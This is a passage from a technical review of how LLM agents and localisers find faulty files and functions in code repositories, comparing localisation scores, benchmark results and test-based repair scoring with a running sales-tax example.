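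Running the program can also mislead an agent about where to make the repair. If the agent rewrote `net` to add tax, the four failing tests would pass, just as they did for the mutation tool. Before editing a shared function, a careful agent would look for other code that uses it.

Xia and colleagues argued in 2024 that agents were more trouble than they were worth. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one issue, misuse its tools, and let one wrong step affect everything after it. Chen and colleagues' comparison suggests that this depended on the model. The figures show how often each system ranked the right file first on SWE-bench Lite:

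| System | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 67.2% | 72.6% |
| OpenHands | 61.0% | 76.3% |
| SWE-agent | 57.3% | 77.4% |

Agentless, which follows fixed steps, scored higher than both agents with GPT-4o but lower than both with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The stronger model raised SWE-agent's score by 20 points and Agentless's by only five, probably because an agent leaves more decisions to the model. Both models are now old, but Shi and colleagues' agents opened a gold file at high rates, which suggests that the trend continued.

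### Exact answers from compilers and editors

A repair system can find some import faults without using a model to search. After a rename, a compiler or type checker can list the outdated imports. The system can run either tool first and pass the list to the model, or an agent can run the tool from the command line.

Code editors get similar information from a language server, a program that tracks the names in a project while somebody edits it. The server can show where a name is defined, list the places that use it, and rename it everywhere at once. An agent that used the rename command on `gross` would be much less likely to leave an outdated import behind than one that edited the files one by one.

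These tools report no error for the wrong tax import. But if the agent looks up the definition of `total` in `invoice.py`, a language server can follow the import through `pricing.py` to `net` without running any code. The model still has to infer that an invoice should add tax. Developers could give amounts with and without tax different types, so that the checker would report an error if the functions were swapped.

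Checkers handle names chosen at run time poorly. Their warnings can also remain after a correct repair, as Chen and Li found, so an agent that kept editing until every warning disappeared could do a lot of damage. It is safer to run the checker before and after each edit and look only at the warnings that changed. If an agent renamed `gross` but forgot to update `receipts.py`, a new warning would point to the missed import, even if no test loaded that file.

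## What do localisation scores measure?

A localiser usually returns a ranked list of files, which a benchmark compares with the gold files. Benchmarks can score this comparison in several ways, and the same list can get full marks on one measure and zero on another. Even full marks don't show how the localiser chose a file, or whether it could identify the function to change.

### One answer, six scores

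These are common scores for a single task:

```
Hit@k             1 if any of the first k files named is a gold file, otherwise 0
Reciprocal rank   1 / (position of the first gold file in the list), or 0 if there is none
Precision         gold files named / all files named
Recall            gold files named / all gold files
F1                2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
All-gold          1 if the list contains every gold file, otherwise 0
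```

Al Awad and Ivanov (2026) give formulas for the first five in *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization*, and *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* defines the last.

Suppose a fix to the sales tax program changes `tax.py`, `pricing.py` and `receipts.py`, and a localiser ranks `tax.py` first and `invoice.py` second. The first file is a gold file, so Hit@1 and reciprocal rank are both 1. One of the two listed files is gold, so precision is 1/2. The list includes one of the three gold files, so recall is 1/3. F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, is 2 × 1/2 × 1/3 ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4. All-gold is 0 because the localiser missed two gold files.

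Other answers to the same task would score differently:

| Files named, in order | Hit@1 | Reciprocal rank | Precision | Recall | F1 | All-gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tax`, `invoice` | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0 |
| `tax` | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| `invoice`, `tax`, `pricing`, `receipts` | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1 |
| `tax`, `pricing`, `receipts`, then 27 other files | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1 |

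The third answer is probably the most useful for making the fix, but it is the only one with a Hit@1 of zero. The fourth does badly only on precision and F1, the two scores that penalise extra files. Because the other scores don't, researchers often count only the first few files. *ArkEval* (2026), a benchmark for repairing programs in the ArkTS language, also reports how many files each system names, so readers can see when a better score comes from a longer list.

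The scores can differ widely for the same localiser. In results from Shi and colleagues, the localiser CoSIL, using GPT-5.6 Luna, put a correct location first in 338 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Only one of its lists had no wrong locations, presumably because it nearly always names several locations.

The same name can also refer to different scores. Sehgal and colleagues use "Acc@k" for what Al Awad and Ivanov call Hit@k. In *MM-IssueLoc* (2026), a benchmark whose bug reports include images, and in the LocAgent study by Chen, Tang and colleagues, Acc@k requires all the gold files to be among the first k. The answer `tax`, `invoice` would therefore have an Acc@5 of 1 under the first definition and 0 under the second. The two definitions agree on SWE-bench Lite, where each fix changes one file. RepoDebug has two line scores that differ in the same way, one for finding any faulty line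 and one for finding them all.

Benchmarks then average the scores, and the result also depends on the method of averaging. Suppose a system names the only gold file for one issue and one of 11 gold files for another, and names no wrong files. Its F1 scores are 1 and 0.17, which average 0.58. Pooling the files from both issues before calculating F1 gives 0.29, because the system missed 10 of the 12 gold files. *Exploration Structure*, whose issues have between one and 11 gold files, reports F1 calculated both ways.

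### Why all-gold falls as fixes get larger

Suppose a localiser has an 80% chance of naming each gold file, independently of the others. For a fix that changes n files, the localiser has a 1 − 0.2ⁿ chance of naming at least one of them and a 0.8ⁿ chance of naming them all.

| Gold files | At least one named | All named |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 51.2% |
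| 5 | 99.97% | 32.8% |

The localiser is equally good in every row. A larger fix makes it easier to hit at least one file but harder to find them all. A cutoff can make a complete answer impossible, since a system that may name only five files cannot cover a six-file fix.

Real localisers don't find files independently. An agent that opens `pricing.py` can follow the import to `tax.py`, which should slow the fall in all-gold, but real results still show a fall. Al Awad and Ivanov tested five small models on SWE-bench Verified, where the average task had 1.24 gold files, and on tasks from 153 other repositories, where the average was 2.27. The best model, GLM-4.7-Flash, put a gold file first about equally often in both sets (75.4% and 77.2%). It named all the gold files and no others in 56.9% of tasks in the first set and 43.0% in the second. The repositories in the second set were much smaller,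 which should have made the search easier, so the larger fixes are a likely reason for the drop.

Al Awad and Ivanov argue that the right score depends on how the list of files will be used. If a repair agent can still search the repository, one correct file may be enough to start from, and Hit@k is a sensible measure. If the repair stage can read only the files on the list, it cannot look up a missing one, so F1 or an exact match is more informative.

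The choice of localisation score can reverse the ranking of two models. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder-30B had a gold file in its top three more often than Qwen3-30B (73.2% against 69.3%), but it less often matched the gold files exactly (44.5% against 55.7%).

### Reading code or matching names?

If a customer reports a problem with an invoice and a model picks `invoice.py`, the model may have understood the code or only matched the word. It gets the same score either way. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (Chen, Lao and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by changing the file names that models saw and leaving the code unchanged.

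For each of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a BM25 search picked 100 candidate files. A language model then scored the candidates one at a time. Its prompt contained the bug report, the file's path, and a question about whether the file was likely to need changing. Some versions also included up to 50 lines from the top of the file. A file's score was how strongly the model favoured "Yes" over "No", and the highest-scoring file ranked first.

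The researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-14B for this job, one with the previews and one without. Each training example paired one file that developers had changed with eight unchanged files, chosen because their words also matched the report. The researchers tested first with the real paths, then with paths made of meaningless codes, so that `cirq/value/linear_dict.py` became `d_f4e8/d_a406/m_008e.py`.

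| Model | Gold file first, real names | Gold file first, meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with code previews | 57.0% | 39.7% |
| Trained without code | 55.7% | 0.3% |

With real names, the two models' scores differed by only four tasks, so the ordinary benchmark score would not show that only one of them could use code. With meaningless names, the model without code got one of 300 tasks right, which is no better than guessing. The other model relied on the previews and got 119 right.

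Chen and colleagues also hid 80% of the body lines in the previews they gave to a smaller model. Its score fell only from 49.3% to 48.3% when the code had real names, but it fell sharply when the names were meaningless. The model could use the body lines, but it rarely needed them when the names were informative.

Another experiment made the names and the code conflict by swapping the gold file's path with that of one other candidate, in tasks where the larger model with previews had ranked the gold file first. Even when the other file was chosen at random, the model now ranked it first in 63.4% of cases. With the original names, a random file had come first in only 0.4% of tasks. In the sales tax program, this would be like blaming `logo.py` because somebody had renamed it `pricing.py`.

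Relying on names is often reasonable, since developers name files after what the code does. The previews were also weak evidence, because the first 50 lines of a file are often imports and comments, with the faulty code further down. The preview would often show a wrong import, but the study gives no separate score for such faults.

File names in real projects are also seldom as misleading as the swapped ones. Chen and colleagues found 862 bug reports whose gold file had been renamed. When they showed the model the file's oldest name, the share of gold files ranked first fell from 22.1% to 18.7%. That drop is much smaller than in the artificial tests, although only one file in each task had an outdated name.

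Training can make a model less dependent on names. The researchers trained another copy of the 14B model with the paths shuffled in half of its examples. It followed a swapped name to a random file in only 1.1% of cases, and its accuracy with real names was no worse. But in 7B models, the same training lowered accuracy with real names from 54.3% to 48.6%, so a team choosing between the 7B models by benchmark score would pick the one that depends more on names.

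### Systems that can open files

A localiser that can search the repository and read whole files relies less on informative names. Chen and colleagues tested four such systems on 193 SWE-bench Lite tasks, again with real and meaningless paths. Agentless and Moatless are published systems, and the other two rows are models with simple tools for listing files, searching code and opening files.

| System | Model | Gold file first, real names | Gold file first, meaningless names |
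|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 135 of 193 | 0 of 193 |
| Simple tools | GPT-4.1-mini | 142 of 193 | 92 of 193 |
| Moatless | GPT-4o | 143 of 193 | 131 of 193 |
| Simple tools | gpt-6.1-sol | 188 of 193 | 188 of 193 |

The first step of Agentless uses only file names. It put a gold file first in 140 tasks when the names were real and in none when they were meaningless. Moatless, which used the same model but relies more on searching the code, lost only 12 tasks. The effect of meaningless names therefore depends heavily on the system's design.

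Whether accuracy falls also depends on the model. GPT-4.1-mini and gpt-6.1-sol had the same tools and the same limits on using them, but only GPT-4.1-mini lost accuracy. Some of its runs ended without an answer because of technical errors, but even on the most favourable assumption about those runs, its accuracy fell by 13 percentage points.

The meaningless paths also made imports harder to follow. The code inside the files was unchanged, so a line such as `from tax import gross` would remain, but no file would be called `tax.py`. A system would have to search for the definition of `gross` instead.

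The gpt-6.1-sol result is good evidence that a strong model can find the right file without help from the file's name, but weaker evidence that the model worked out the fault by reading. The model may also have remembered some of the tasks, as other models did in the tests by Chen, Yang and colleagues. Remembering a file's path would not help here, but a model that remembered a function's name could still search for it.

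### When the report describes a different file

Matching names works well when the bug report describes the faulty file. In the example of the wrong tax import, the bug report's wording suggests `invoice.py` and `tax.py`, but the fault is in `pricing.py`. A localiser that depends on names could score well on a benchmark and still do badly on faults whose failures appear in another file.

*RepoNav* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from docling, a program that converts documents. The problem appeared in the Markdown output, but the gold file was `msword_backend.py`, which handles Word documents at an earlier stage. An agent with an ordinary code search stayed near the Markdown code because that code shared words with the bug report.

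In the LocAgent study, Chen, Tang and colleagues counted the links in their code graph between the functions each issue mentioned and the functions the fix changed. Every method they tested became less accurate as the number of links grew. Agents handled this better than the other methods, while Agentless did worse than a plain embedding search when it had to find functions the issue didn't mention.

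An average over all tasks mixes reports that name a gold file with reports that don't. Benchmarks could make their scores more useful for cross-file faults by giving a separate result for the reports that don't, which were about half of those that Sehgal and colleagues collected.

### From the right file to the right function

A file may contain dozens of functions, so a localiser can find the right file without finding the faulty function. Chen, Lao and colleagues measured this on 1,113 issues from GREPO, a collection of Python bug reports. Four models ranked the files, and a second stage then ranked the functions in each model's top ten files. The file rankings produced 2,356 hits, and in 1,060 of these (45.0%) the top-ranked function was one that the developers had changed.

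Most of the misses came from the second stage rather than from poor file rankings. In 1,186 of the remaining 1,296 cases, a changed function was among the candidates, but the second stage ranked another function above it.

That stage received the bug report, the file path, a summary of the file in at most 200 characters, and each function's name, but not the functions' code. It depended heavily on the names. For one of the file rankers, a version without special training chose a correct function after 27.7% of file hits, but after only 8.6% when codes such as `fn_0000` replaced the names. When gpt-6.1-sol compared the same functions side by side, also without their code, it scored about 36 percentage points higher than the version without special training. The 45.0% figure therefore comes from a fairly weak method of choosing functions, and better systems should find a correct function after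 more of their file hits.

Chai and colleagues found a similar gap in agents that could read the code. They tested seven models on the 560 tasks in LocBench, which include feature requests and performance problems as well as bugs. When an agent missed the correct function, it had already reached the correct file in 44% to 58% of cases, depending on the model and the search tools.

They attribute many of these misses to agents settling on a prominent function, such as one that users call directly, without checking the others in the file. Their RepoNav interface groups search results by file, shows a few neighbouring functions, and prompts the agent to list the rest. The table gives the average for the seven models. An answer counts as correct only if all the gold files or functions are in the top five.

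| What the agent could use | Files | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | 73.3% | 44.1% |
| Command line and code search | 75.3% | 48.4% |
| The same, plus a tool that lists a file's contents | 75.5% | 50.9% |
| RepoNav | 77.4% | 55.7% |

RepoNav helped mostly at the function level. With GPT-OSS-120B, it used about twice as many tokens as ordinary code search. It also failed on one task from yt-dlp, a video downloader, where the agent reached the right file but stopped at functions that called the faulty ones.

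Part of the gap between the file and function columns arises because a fix may change more functions than files. If it changes three functions in one file, finding all three is harder than finding the file, just as all-gold is harder to achieve for larger fixes. The breakdown of individual misses is more direct evidence that agents choose the wrong function after finding the right file.

### Is the developers' fix the only right answer?

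Function-level scores, such as those for CuraLoc and LocAgent, do not account for a wrong import at the top of a file. Shi and colleagues found that 41 of the 500 reference patches in SWE-bench Verified change no existing function or method. Of these, 19 change code at the file or class level, where most imports are, and 18 add a new method.

Line-level scores have a similar gap. In 100 of the 500 tasks, the developers only added lines, so the old code has no line that corresponds to the fix. The benchmark has to either count a nearby line as the answer or drop the task.

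Even when the fix changes existing code, there may be other places to repair the fault, as with the renamed `gross`. If the developers restored the old name in `tax.py`, a localiser that named only `pricing.py` would get zero on all six scores.

Shi and colleagues estimated how often successful repairs of the same bug use different locations. They ran each of three models up to four times on every bug in SWE-bench Verified and Defects4J, once without location hints and three times with hints from different localisers. When a model fixed the same bug at least twice, as judged by the benchmark's tests, they compared its patches.

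| | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with at least two successful patches | 1,095 | 1,851 |
| Patches changed different files | 127 (11.6%) | 184 (9.9%) |
| Patches changed different lines | 430 (39.3%) | 827 (44.7%) |

When two successful patches change different files, at most one of them can match the reference patch exactly. The reference patch is therefore an incomplete answer key in at least some of these cases, and this problem is much larger for lines than for files.

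The figures are only a rough guide to how many valid locations a fault has. Two patches may share the essential change and differ only because one also tidies another file. Some patches may be wrong despite passing the tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three repair systems on SWE-bench Verified in which 7.8% of the test-passing patches were incorrect. On the other hand, each comparison covers only one model, which may tend to repeat its approach. Patches from different models or programmers would probably vary more.

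Shi and colleagues also read 40 runs in which the hints contained no location from the reference patch. In 23 of them, the agent made its main edit in the suggested code, and nine of those repairs passed the tests. A score based on the reference patch would have counted the hints in those nine runs as failures.

Some studies treat the developers' choice of files as a condition for success. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which tested agents on bugs that need changes in several places, counts a fault as located only if the agent edited every file that the developers changed. It describes this as necessary for a correct fix, but also acknowledges that equivalent patches may change different files. If so, an agent can miss one of the developers' files and still repair the fault.

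A benchmark could reduce the problem by collecting several working patches for each bug and accepting the locations used in any of them. Somebody would have to check that those patches were correct, which would be less convenient than using a single patch from the project's history. The extra work would be most worthwhile for line-level scores, where Shi and colleagues found that successful repairs differed in about four cases out of ten.

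## Do systems find every file that must change?

Most current systems find the right file when a fix changes only one, but they often miss some of the files when it changes several. In a 2026 test on three Python projects, the better systems named the right file for about nine in ten one-file fixes, but they named every file for only 29% to 38% of the fixes that changed several.

### How often the question arises

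That test comes from *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization*, by Fattha, Chua and colleagues, who also counted the files changed in two popular benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, 14.2% of the tasks change more than one file, compared with 85.6% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger tasks.

A high score on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence that a system can find every file that must change. *RepoMirage* (2026) reports that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the Verified tasks it resolved, and three or fewer in 88.0%.

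Fixes are larger still in some other languages. *MobileDev-Bench* (Fakorede, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.2 files per fix for SWE-bench Verified, 9.8 for a Rust benchmark and 12.9 for its own 407 mobile app tasks. A few huge changes raise that last average, and the median is five.

Many of these tasks do not involve fixing a fault. In the mobile app collection, 44.2% of tasks fix bugs and the rest add or improve features. Adding a command-line option, for example, may require changes to the file that reads the command, the library behind it and the user guide, whereas fixing a wrong import usually takes a much smaller change.

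Feature tasks are still relevant because they involve part of the same search. A developer who adds an input to `gross` has to find every file that calls it, just as one who renames it has to find every file that imports it. But a feature request comes with no failure to trace, and developers can choose where to put some of the new code, so scores on these tasks may understate how well a system would find all the files affected by a rename.

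### A test on 105 issues

Fattha and colleagues took 105 issues from Ansible (an automation tool), Open Library (a web application), and qutebrowser (a web browser). Their gold files were the files the developers changed, including documentation but excluding tests, changelogs, and files for building and maintaining the project. This left 324 of the 727 changed files, about three per issue. Of the 105 issues, 22 had one gold file and 83 had more.

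The researchers gave each agent a copy of the project from just before the fix, with no record of earlier or later changes. They also logged what the agents did. They had to repeat four runs in which an agent's search had turned up the researchers' files listing the answers.

They tested six set-ups with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model:

1. The model reads the issue and nothing else.
2. It can also run Python code to list, search and read files, one action at a time.
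3. It has the same Python console in a different agent program, called the coordinator, with a new prompt and different limits.
4. The coordinator also gets ready-made tools for reading and searching files.
5. It also gets a map that divides the repository into areas.
6. It can also consult specialist agents, one for each area.

The table compares these with four published localisers running on the same model and two agents with larger models. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. F1 is calculated over the pooled files from all the issues. The percentages are calculated from the study's all-gold counts, and most are averages over several runs.

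| System | Model | F1 | One gold file: found | Several gold files: all found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repository access | Haiku 4.5 | 0.199 | 35% | 7% |
| Python console | Haiku 4.5 | 0.598 | 90% | 31% |
| Coordinator, console only | Haiku 4.5 | 0.677 | 97% | 30% |
| Coordinator with file tools | Haiku 4.5 | 0.695 | 89% | 38% |
| The same, plus map | Haiku 4.5 | 0.684 | 88% | 35% |
| The same, plus specialists | Haiku 4.5 | 0.664 | 91% | 37% |
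| RRL | Haiku 4.5 | 0.375 | 73% | 12% |
| CoSIL | Haiku 4.5 | 0.378 | 82% | 17% |
| Agentless | Haiku 4.5 | 0.395 | 73% | 14% |
| LocAgent | Haiku 4.5 | 0.540 | 94% | 35% |
| Python console | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.714 | 91% | 29% |
| Codex | GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.751 | 95% | 35% |

Letting the model explore made by far the biggest difference. Without the file tools, the model wrote its own searches in Python, so adding the tools raised F1 by only 0.019, which could be chance. The map and the specialists didn't help, and neither did telling the coordinator to consult the specialists on every issue or giving it Agentless's list as a starting point.

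Codex had the highest F1, but it found every file that had to change no more often than Haiku with file tools did. Its main advantage was naming fewer wrong files. On the 19 Ansible issues from 2020, both systems found 64.0% of SWE-bench Pro's own gold files, but 76.1% of the files Codex named were right, compared with 62.9% for Haiku.

LocAgent also found all the files about as often as Codex, but it listed many more wrong ones. Its F1 rises to 0.586 if only its first three files count, still the best result for a published localiser. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these localisers because their designers tuned them for larger models and they search only Python files, while 18% of the gold files were of other types. On Python files alone, LocAgent's first three files scored 0.647, compared with 0.719 for the coordinator with file tools.

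Longer lists are not an easy solution. When the researchers merged the answers of Agentless and the coordinator with specialists, the combined lists contained 73.4% of the gold files, but 61% of the files on them were wrong.

### Issues newer than the model

Haiku could not have memorised the fixes for 19 of the Ansible issues, which date from January to May 2026, because its training data ends in July 2025. On those issues, the coordinator with file tools had an F1 of 0.776 and found every gold file for an average of 12.7 of the 19. Without repository access, the model still had an F1 of 0.322, probably because it had learned how Ansible organises its files.

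The coordinator did worse on the 19 Ansible issues from 2020, with an F1 of 0.618 and 6.3 complete answers. But those fixes were larger, with 66 gold files in total compared with 44 for the 2026 issues, so the two scores don't show how much the model's age matters.

The 2026 issues may also have had clearer descriptions. Many had no self-contained report, so the researchers had Codex write one for each issue, with access to the developers' fix. Codex's reports named no gold files, and they mentioned the functions and settings that the fix changed about as often as the SWE-bench Pro reports did. They could still be easier to follow than a typical user's complaint.

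### Files that don't exist yet

The 105 fixes created ten new source files and 175 other files, such as tests and changelog entries. The best systems predicted the exact path of 30% of the new source files and 2% of the rest.

Agentless, CoSIL and LocAgent choose from existing files, so they can't name a new one. An agent can, but it has to guess the name the developers chose. In the circular import from the sales tax program, one good repair moves `PLACES` to a third file. A programmer might call that file `constants.py`, `settings.py` or `rounding.py`, and all three would work. A localiser that chose a different name from the developers would get no credit for the file. Low scores for new files are therefore partly due to arbitrary differences in naming.

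A model without repository access names files that neither exist in the repository nor belong in the fix. Such source files made up 36% of the paths Haiku predicted from the issue alone, but only 1% when it used the coordinator with file tools.

### Documentation

How well the systems found documentation depended on the project:

| System | Ansible 2020: code | Ansible 2020: documentation | qutebrowser: code | qutebrowser: documentation |
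|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator with file tools | 71% | 29% | 82% | 85% |
| Codex | 73% | 23% | 69% | 91% |

In qutebrowser, nine of the 11 documentation changes were to one reference page. A program generates that page from a file of settings, so the two always change together. Ansible's documentation changes were to user guides and other prose in 15 different files, and the issues didn't mention them. To find those files, an agent has to work out which pages describe the behaviour it is changing.

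Coding agents do update documentation in ordinary work. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that 41.5% of agents' pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project) changed documentation. This figure doesn't show whether the agents updated every page that needed it.

A missed help page won't crash the program, so an incomplete answer can still lead to a working repair. But documentation and new files explain only some of the incomplete answers. The coordinator with file tools missed at least one gold file in about 54 of the 105 issues. Only 20 issues had documentation among their gold files, and at most ten had a new source file. So in at least 23 or so issues, it must have missed an existing file that wasn't documentation.

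### Links that no import records

Two files can depend on each other even if neither imports the other. In the earlier example of the rounded prices, `save.py` and `load.py` share only a file format. The sales tax program could have similar links:

```
tax.py:        RATE = 0.2
checkout.js:   const total = price * 1.2;
help.md:       Sales tax is 20%.
```

If the tax rate changes, all three files must change. A code graph that records only imports, calls and containment would not connect them. A text search for `RATE` finds only `tax.py`, and a search for `0.2` misses the other two files because each file writes the number differently. An agent has to suspect that the rate appears elsewhere and try several searches.

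Files that must change together are easier to find when they all contain the same text. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) studied add-ons for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which combine scripts with written instructions for the model. In 50 of 64 sampled pull requests, a change to a script was functionally linked to a change in the instructions. One pull request changed a model's identifier in 24 instruction files. No import connects those files, but a search for the old identifier should find them all.

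Some links cross from one repository to another. *WideSWE* (2026) contains 120 tasks that require coordinated changes in several repositories. In 96 of them, one repository provides something that the others use, such as an interface or a data format. In the other 24, several repositories implement the same behaviour separately, for example in versions of a library for different programming languages. These repositories may not refer to each other, so an agent has to know that the other versions exist.

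A project's history can reveal such links, because files that developers have often changed together may need to change together again. Fattha and colleagues removed the history to stop agents from finding the fix, which also removed this evidence. An agent on a real project could use the history, so the test may understate how many linked files agents can find.

### Larger fixes in JavaScript and TypeScript

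*RepoRepair* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a different way to find files. A language model writes a description of every function and file in the repository. An embedding search then compares the issue with the file descriptions and picks about 50 candidates. A second model chooses up to five of these files, and then the functions to edit.

In 79.0% of the 300 Python tasks in SWE-bench Lite, the five files included every file the developers had changed. The figure was 59.8% on SWE-bench Multimodal, which has 517 JavaScript and TypeScript tasks whose reports often include screenshots. Fakorede and colleagues report that fixes in SWE-bench Lite change one file, while those in Multimodal change 3.9 on average. The larger fixes probably explain much of the gap, but the benchmarks also differ in programming language and use of screenshots.

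The system missed files at both steps. In 116 of the 517 tasks, the embedding search didn't return every gold file. In another 92, the search returned them all, but the model left at least one out of its final five.

The written descriptions helped much more on Multimodal, which has larger fixes, than on SWE-bench Lite. When the model had to choose files by path instead, the number of complete answers fell from 309 to 180 on Multimodal and from 237 to 225 on SWE-bench Lite.

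One Multimodal task shows how a description can lead to a file that the issue doesn't point to. In Carbon, a library of interface components, the `light` setting had no effect on list boxes. Agentless Lite, a simpler version of Agentless, edited `ListBox.js`, whose name matched the report. The fault was in `Dropdown.js`, which didn't pass the setting on. RepoRepair picked that file and made the same repair as the developers.

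RepoRepair writes descriptions only for files that contain functions or classes. Pan and colleagues found 26 Multimodal tasks that depended on files with neither, including configuration files, style sheets and entry files such as `index.js`. The `pricing.py` file in the sales tax program contains only an import line, so RepoRepair wouldn't describe it either. Another 13 Multimodal tasks required a new file, which RepoRepair can't create.

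RepoRepair resolved 45.7% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks and 37.1% of the SWE-bench Multimodal ones. Some of its repairs passed the tests without changing every file the developers had changed. In the mapping library OpenLayers, for instance, it resolved 76 of 79 tasks but found all of those files in only 45, so at least 31 repairs left out one or more. Either the tests didn't check what the omitted files did, or the repairs didn't need them.

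### Success by number of files

Fakorede and colleagues adapted Agentless to mobile apps and ran it with four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Depending on the model, Agentless found only 13.8% to 18.6% of the files changed in the reference fixes, and the share fell steeply as fixes involved more files.

The researchers then gave the models the correct files. The models' answers covered 84.5% to 100% of those files in one-file tasks, but only 31.4% to 55.4% across all tasks. They often left out files they had been given, so better search alone would not make their fixes complete. These models are no longer the strongest, and they followed fixed steps instead of working as agents.

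*SWE-GPU-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on software for graphics processors, which often mixes C++, Python and CUDA, a language for Nvidia's chips. The table shows the share of tasks each agent resolved. For comparison, the last two rows show models that received the gold files but had no tools and only one attempt.

| Model and setting | 1–2 files | 3–4 files | 5 or more files |
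|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex, agent | 37.5% | 27.3% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, agent | 29.3% | 20.8% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, agent | 27.8% | 45.0% | 17.1% |
| Kimi K2.5, agent | 31.6% | 40.0% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex, given the files | 24.6% | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, given the files | 23.2% | 22.2% | 9.9% |

All four agents did worst on fixes that involved five or more files, but two did better with three or four files than with one or two. The models that were given the files also did worst on the largest fixes, so finding the files isn't the only difficulty. Larger changes may be harder for other reasons. For example, GPT-5.1-Codex, working as an agent, resolved 37.3% of bug fixes but only 25.6% of new features.

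The newest models do much better overall. GPT-6-Astra resolved 58.3% of the tasks as an agent and 49.2% when given the files. The benchmark doesn't break down these models' results by number of files, so it is unclear whether they still do poorly on fixes that span the most files.

Bugs with larger fixes can also be harder to reproduce. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) measured how often agents could write tests that reproduce a bug. In most languages, agents succeeded less often when the developers' fix changed several files. Without such a test, an agent has less to guide its search and no easy way to tell when the fix is complete.

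The number of files may matter less than how scattered the edits are. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, analysed 45,769 tasks that an agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted. They trained a program to predict which tasks the agent would solve at least once, using features of the developers' patch, the repository and the wording of the issue. The three most useful features were how many lines the patch deleted, how many separate places it edited, and how far apart those places were.

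Given one solved and one unsolved task, the program rated the solved one as more likely to succeed 86.3% of the time. When it had only the wording of the issue, it did so 59.9% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The size and layout of the repository were nearly as informative as the patch, but that result may not carry over to new projects. Al-Haque and Johnson trained and tested the program on different tasks, but these often came from the same repositories, so the program could have learned which projects were difficult for the agent.

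## How do benchmarks decide that a repair worked?

Most repair benchmarks run tests on the patched code and ignore how the patch is written, so they can accept repairs that differ from the developers' own. But the developers usually wrote those tests to check one particular fix, and some tests fail on repairs that work or pass on repairs that don't.

### From a patch to a score

Each SWE-bench task has two sets of hidden tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, so they check whether the reported problem is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the fix, so they check that a repair hasn't broken anything else.

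After the agent edits the code, the benchmark adds both sets of tests and runs them. It counts the task as resolved only if every test passes, so a patch that fails one test out of 50 gets the same score as an empty patch. The resolved rate is the fraction of tasks resolved.

Take the version of the sales tax program in which `pricing.py` wrongly imports `net` as `total`. Suppose there are three hidden tests. The fail-to-pass test checks that an item priced at 100 costs 120. The pass-to-pass tests check that an empty order costs nothing and that `net(120)` is 100. Five possible patches would score as follows:

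| Patch | Item costs 120 | Empty order costs 0 | `net(120)` is 100 | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pricing.py`: import `gross` instead | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| `invoice.py`: import `gross` directly from `tax.py` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| `tax.py`: rewrite `net` so that it adds tax | Pass | Pass | Fail | No |
| `tax.py`: change the rounding in `gross` | Fail | Pass | Pass | No |
| `pricing.py`: import `RATE` instead | Fail | Pass | Pass | No |

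The second patch counts as resolved but leaves the wrong import in place. If `receipts.py` also imported `total` from `pricing.py`, receipts would still show the wrong amounts, and none of these tests would reveal it.

The last two patches get identical results for different reasons. One edits a function that the invoice code never calls, so the system chose the wrong file. The other edits the right line but imports a number where the program needs a function. A resolved rate counts both as failures, so it can't show whether a system needs better search or better edits. To find out, researchers have to read the patches or score localisation separately.

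### Comparing the text of the patch

A benchmark without tests can compare the model's patch with the developers' patch, as RepoDebug does line by line. This is cheap, and it works for programs that nobody can run, but it can reject a correct repair. After the earlier rename of `gross` to `add_tax`, for example, either of these lines repairs the program:

```
pricing.py:   from tax import add_tax as total     # replaces the old import
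tax.py:       gross = add_tax                      # added below the function
```

The two patches change different files and have no lines in common, but `amount_due([100])` returns 120 with either one. An exact-match score would give full marks to the patch the developers chose and zero to the other.

Both patches would pass the invoice test. But if the developers chose the second patch and added a test that begins with `from tax import gross`, the first patch would fail that test because `tax.py` would have nothing called `gross`. That would be fair if the issue included a request to keep the old name working, but not if it only described the invoice crash.

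### A hidden test with an import error

OpenAI found a real case of this in SWE-bench Verified. The task, `pylint-4551`, concerns Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. The issue asks for Pyreverse to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. As part of their fix, the developers wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it:

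```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

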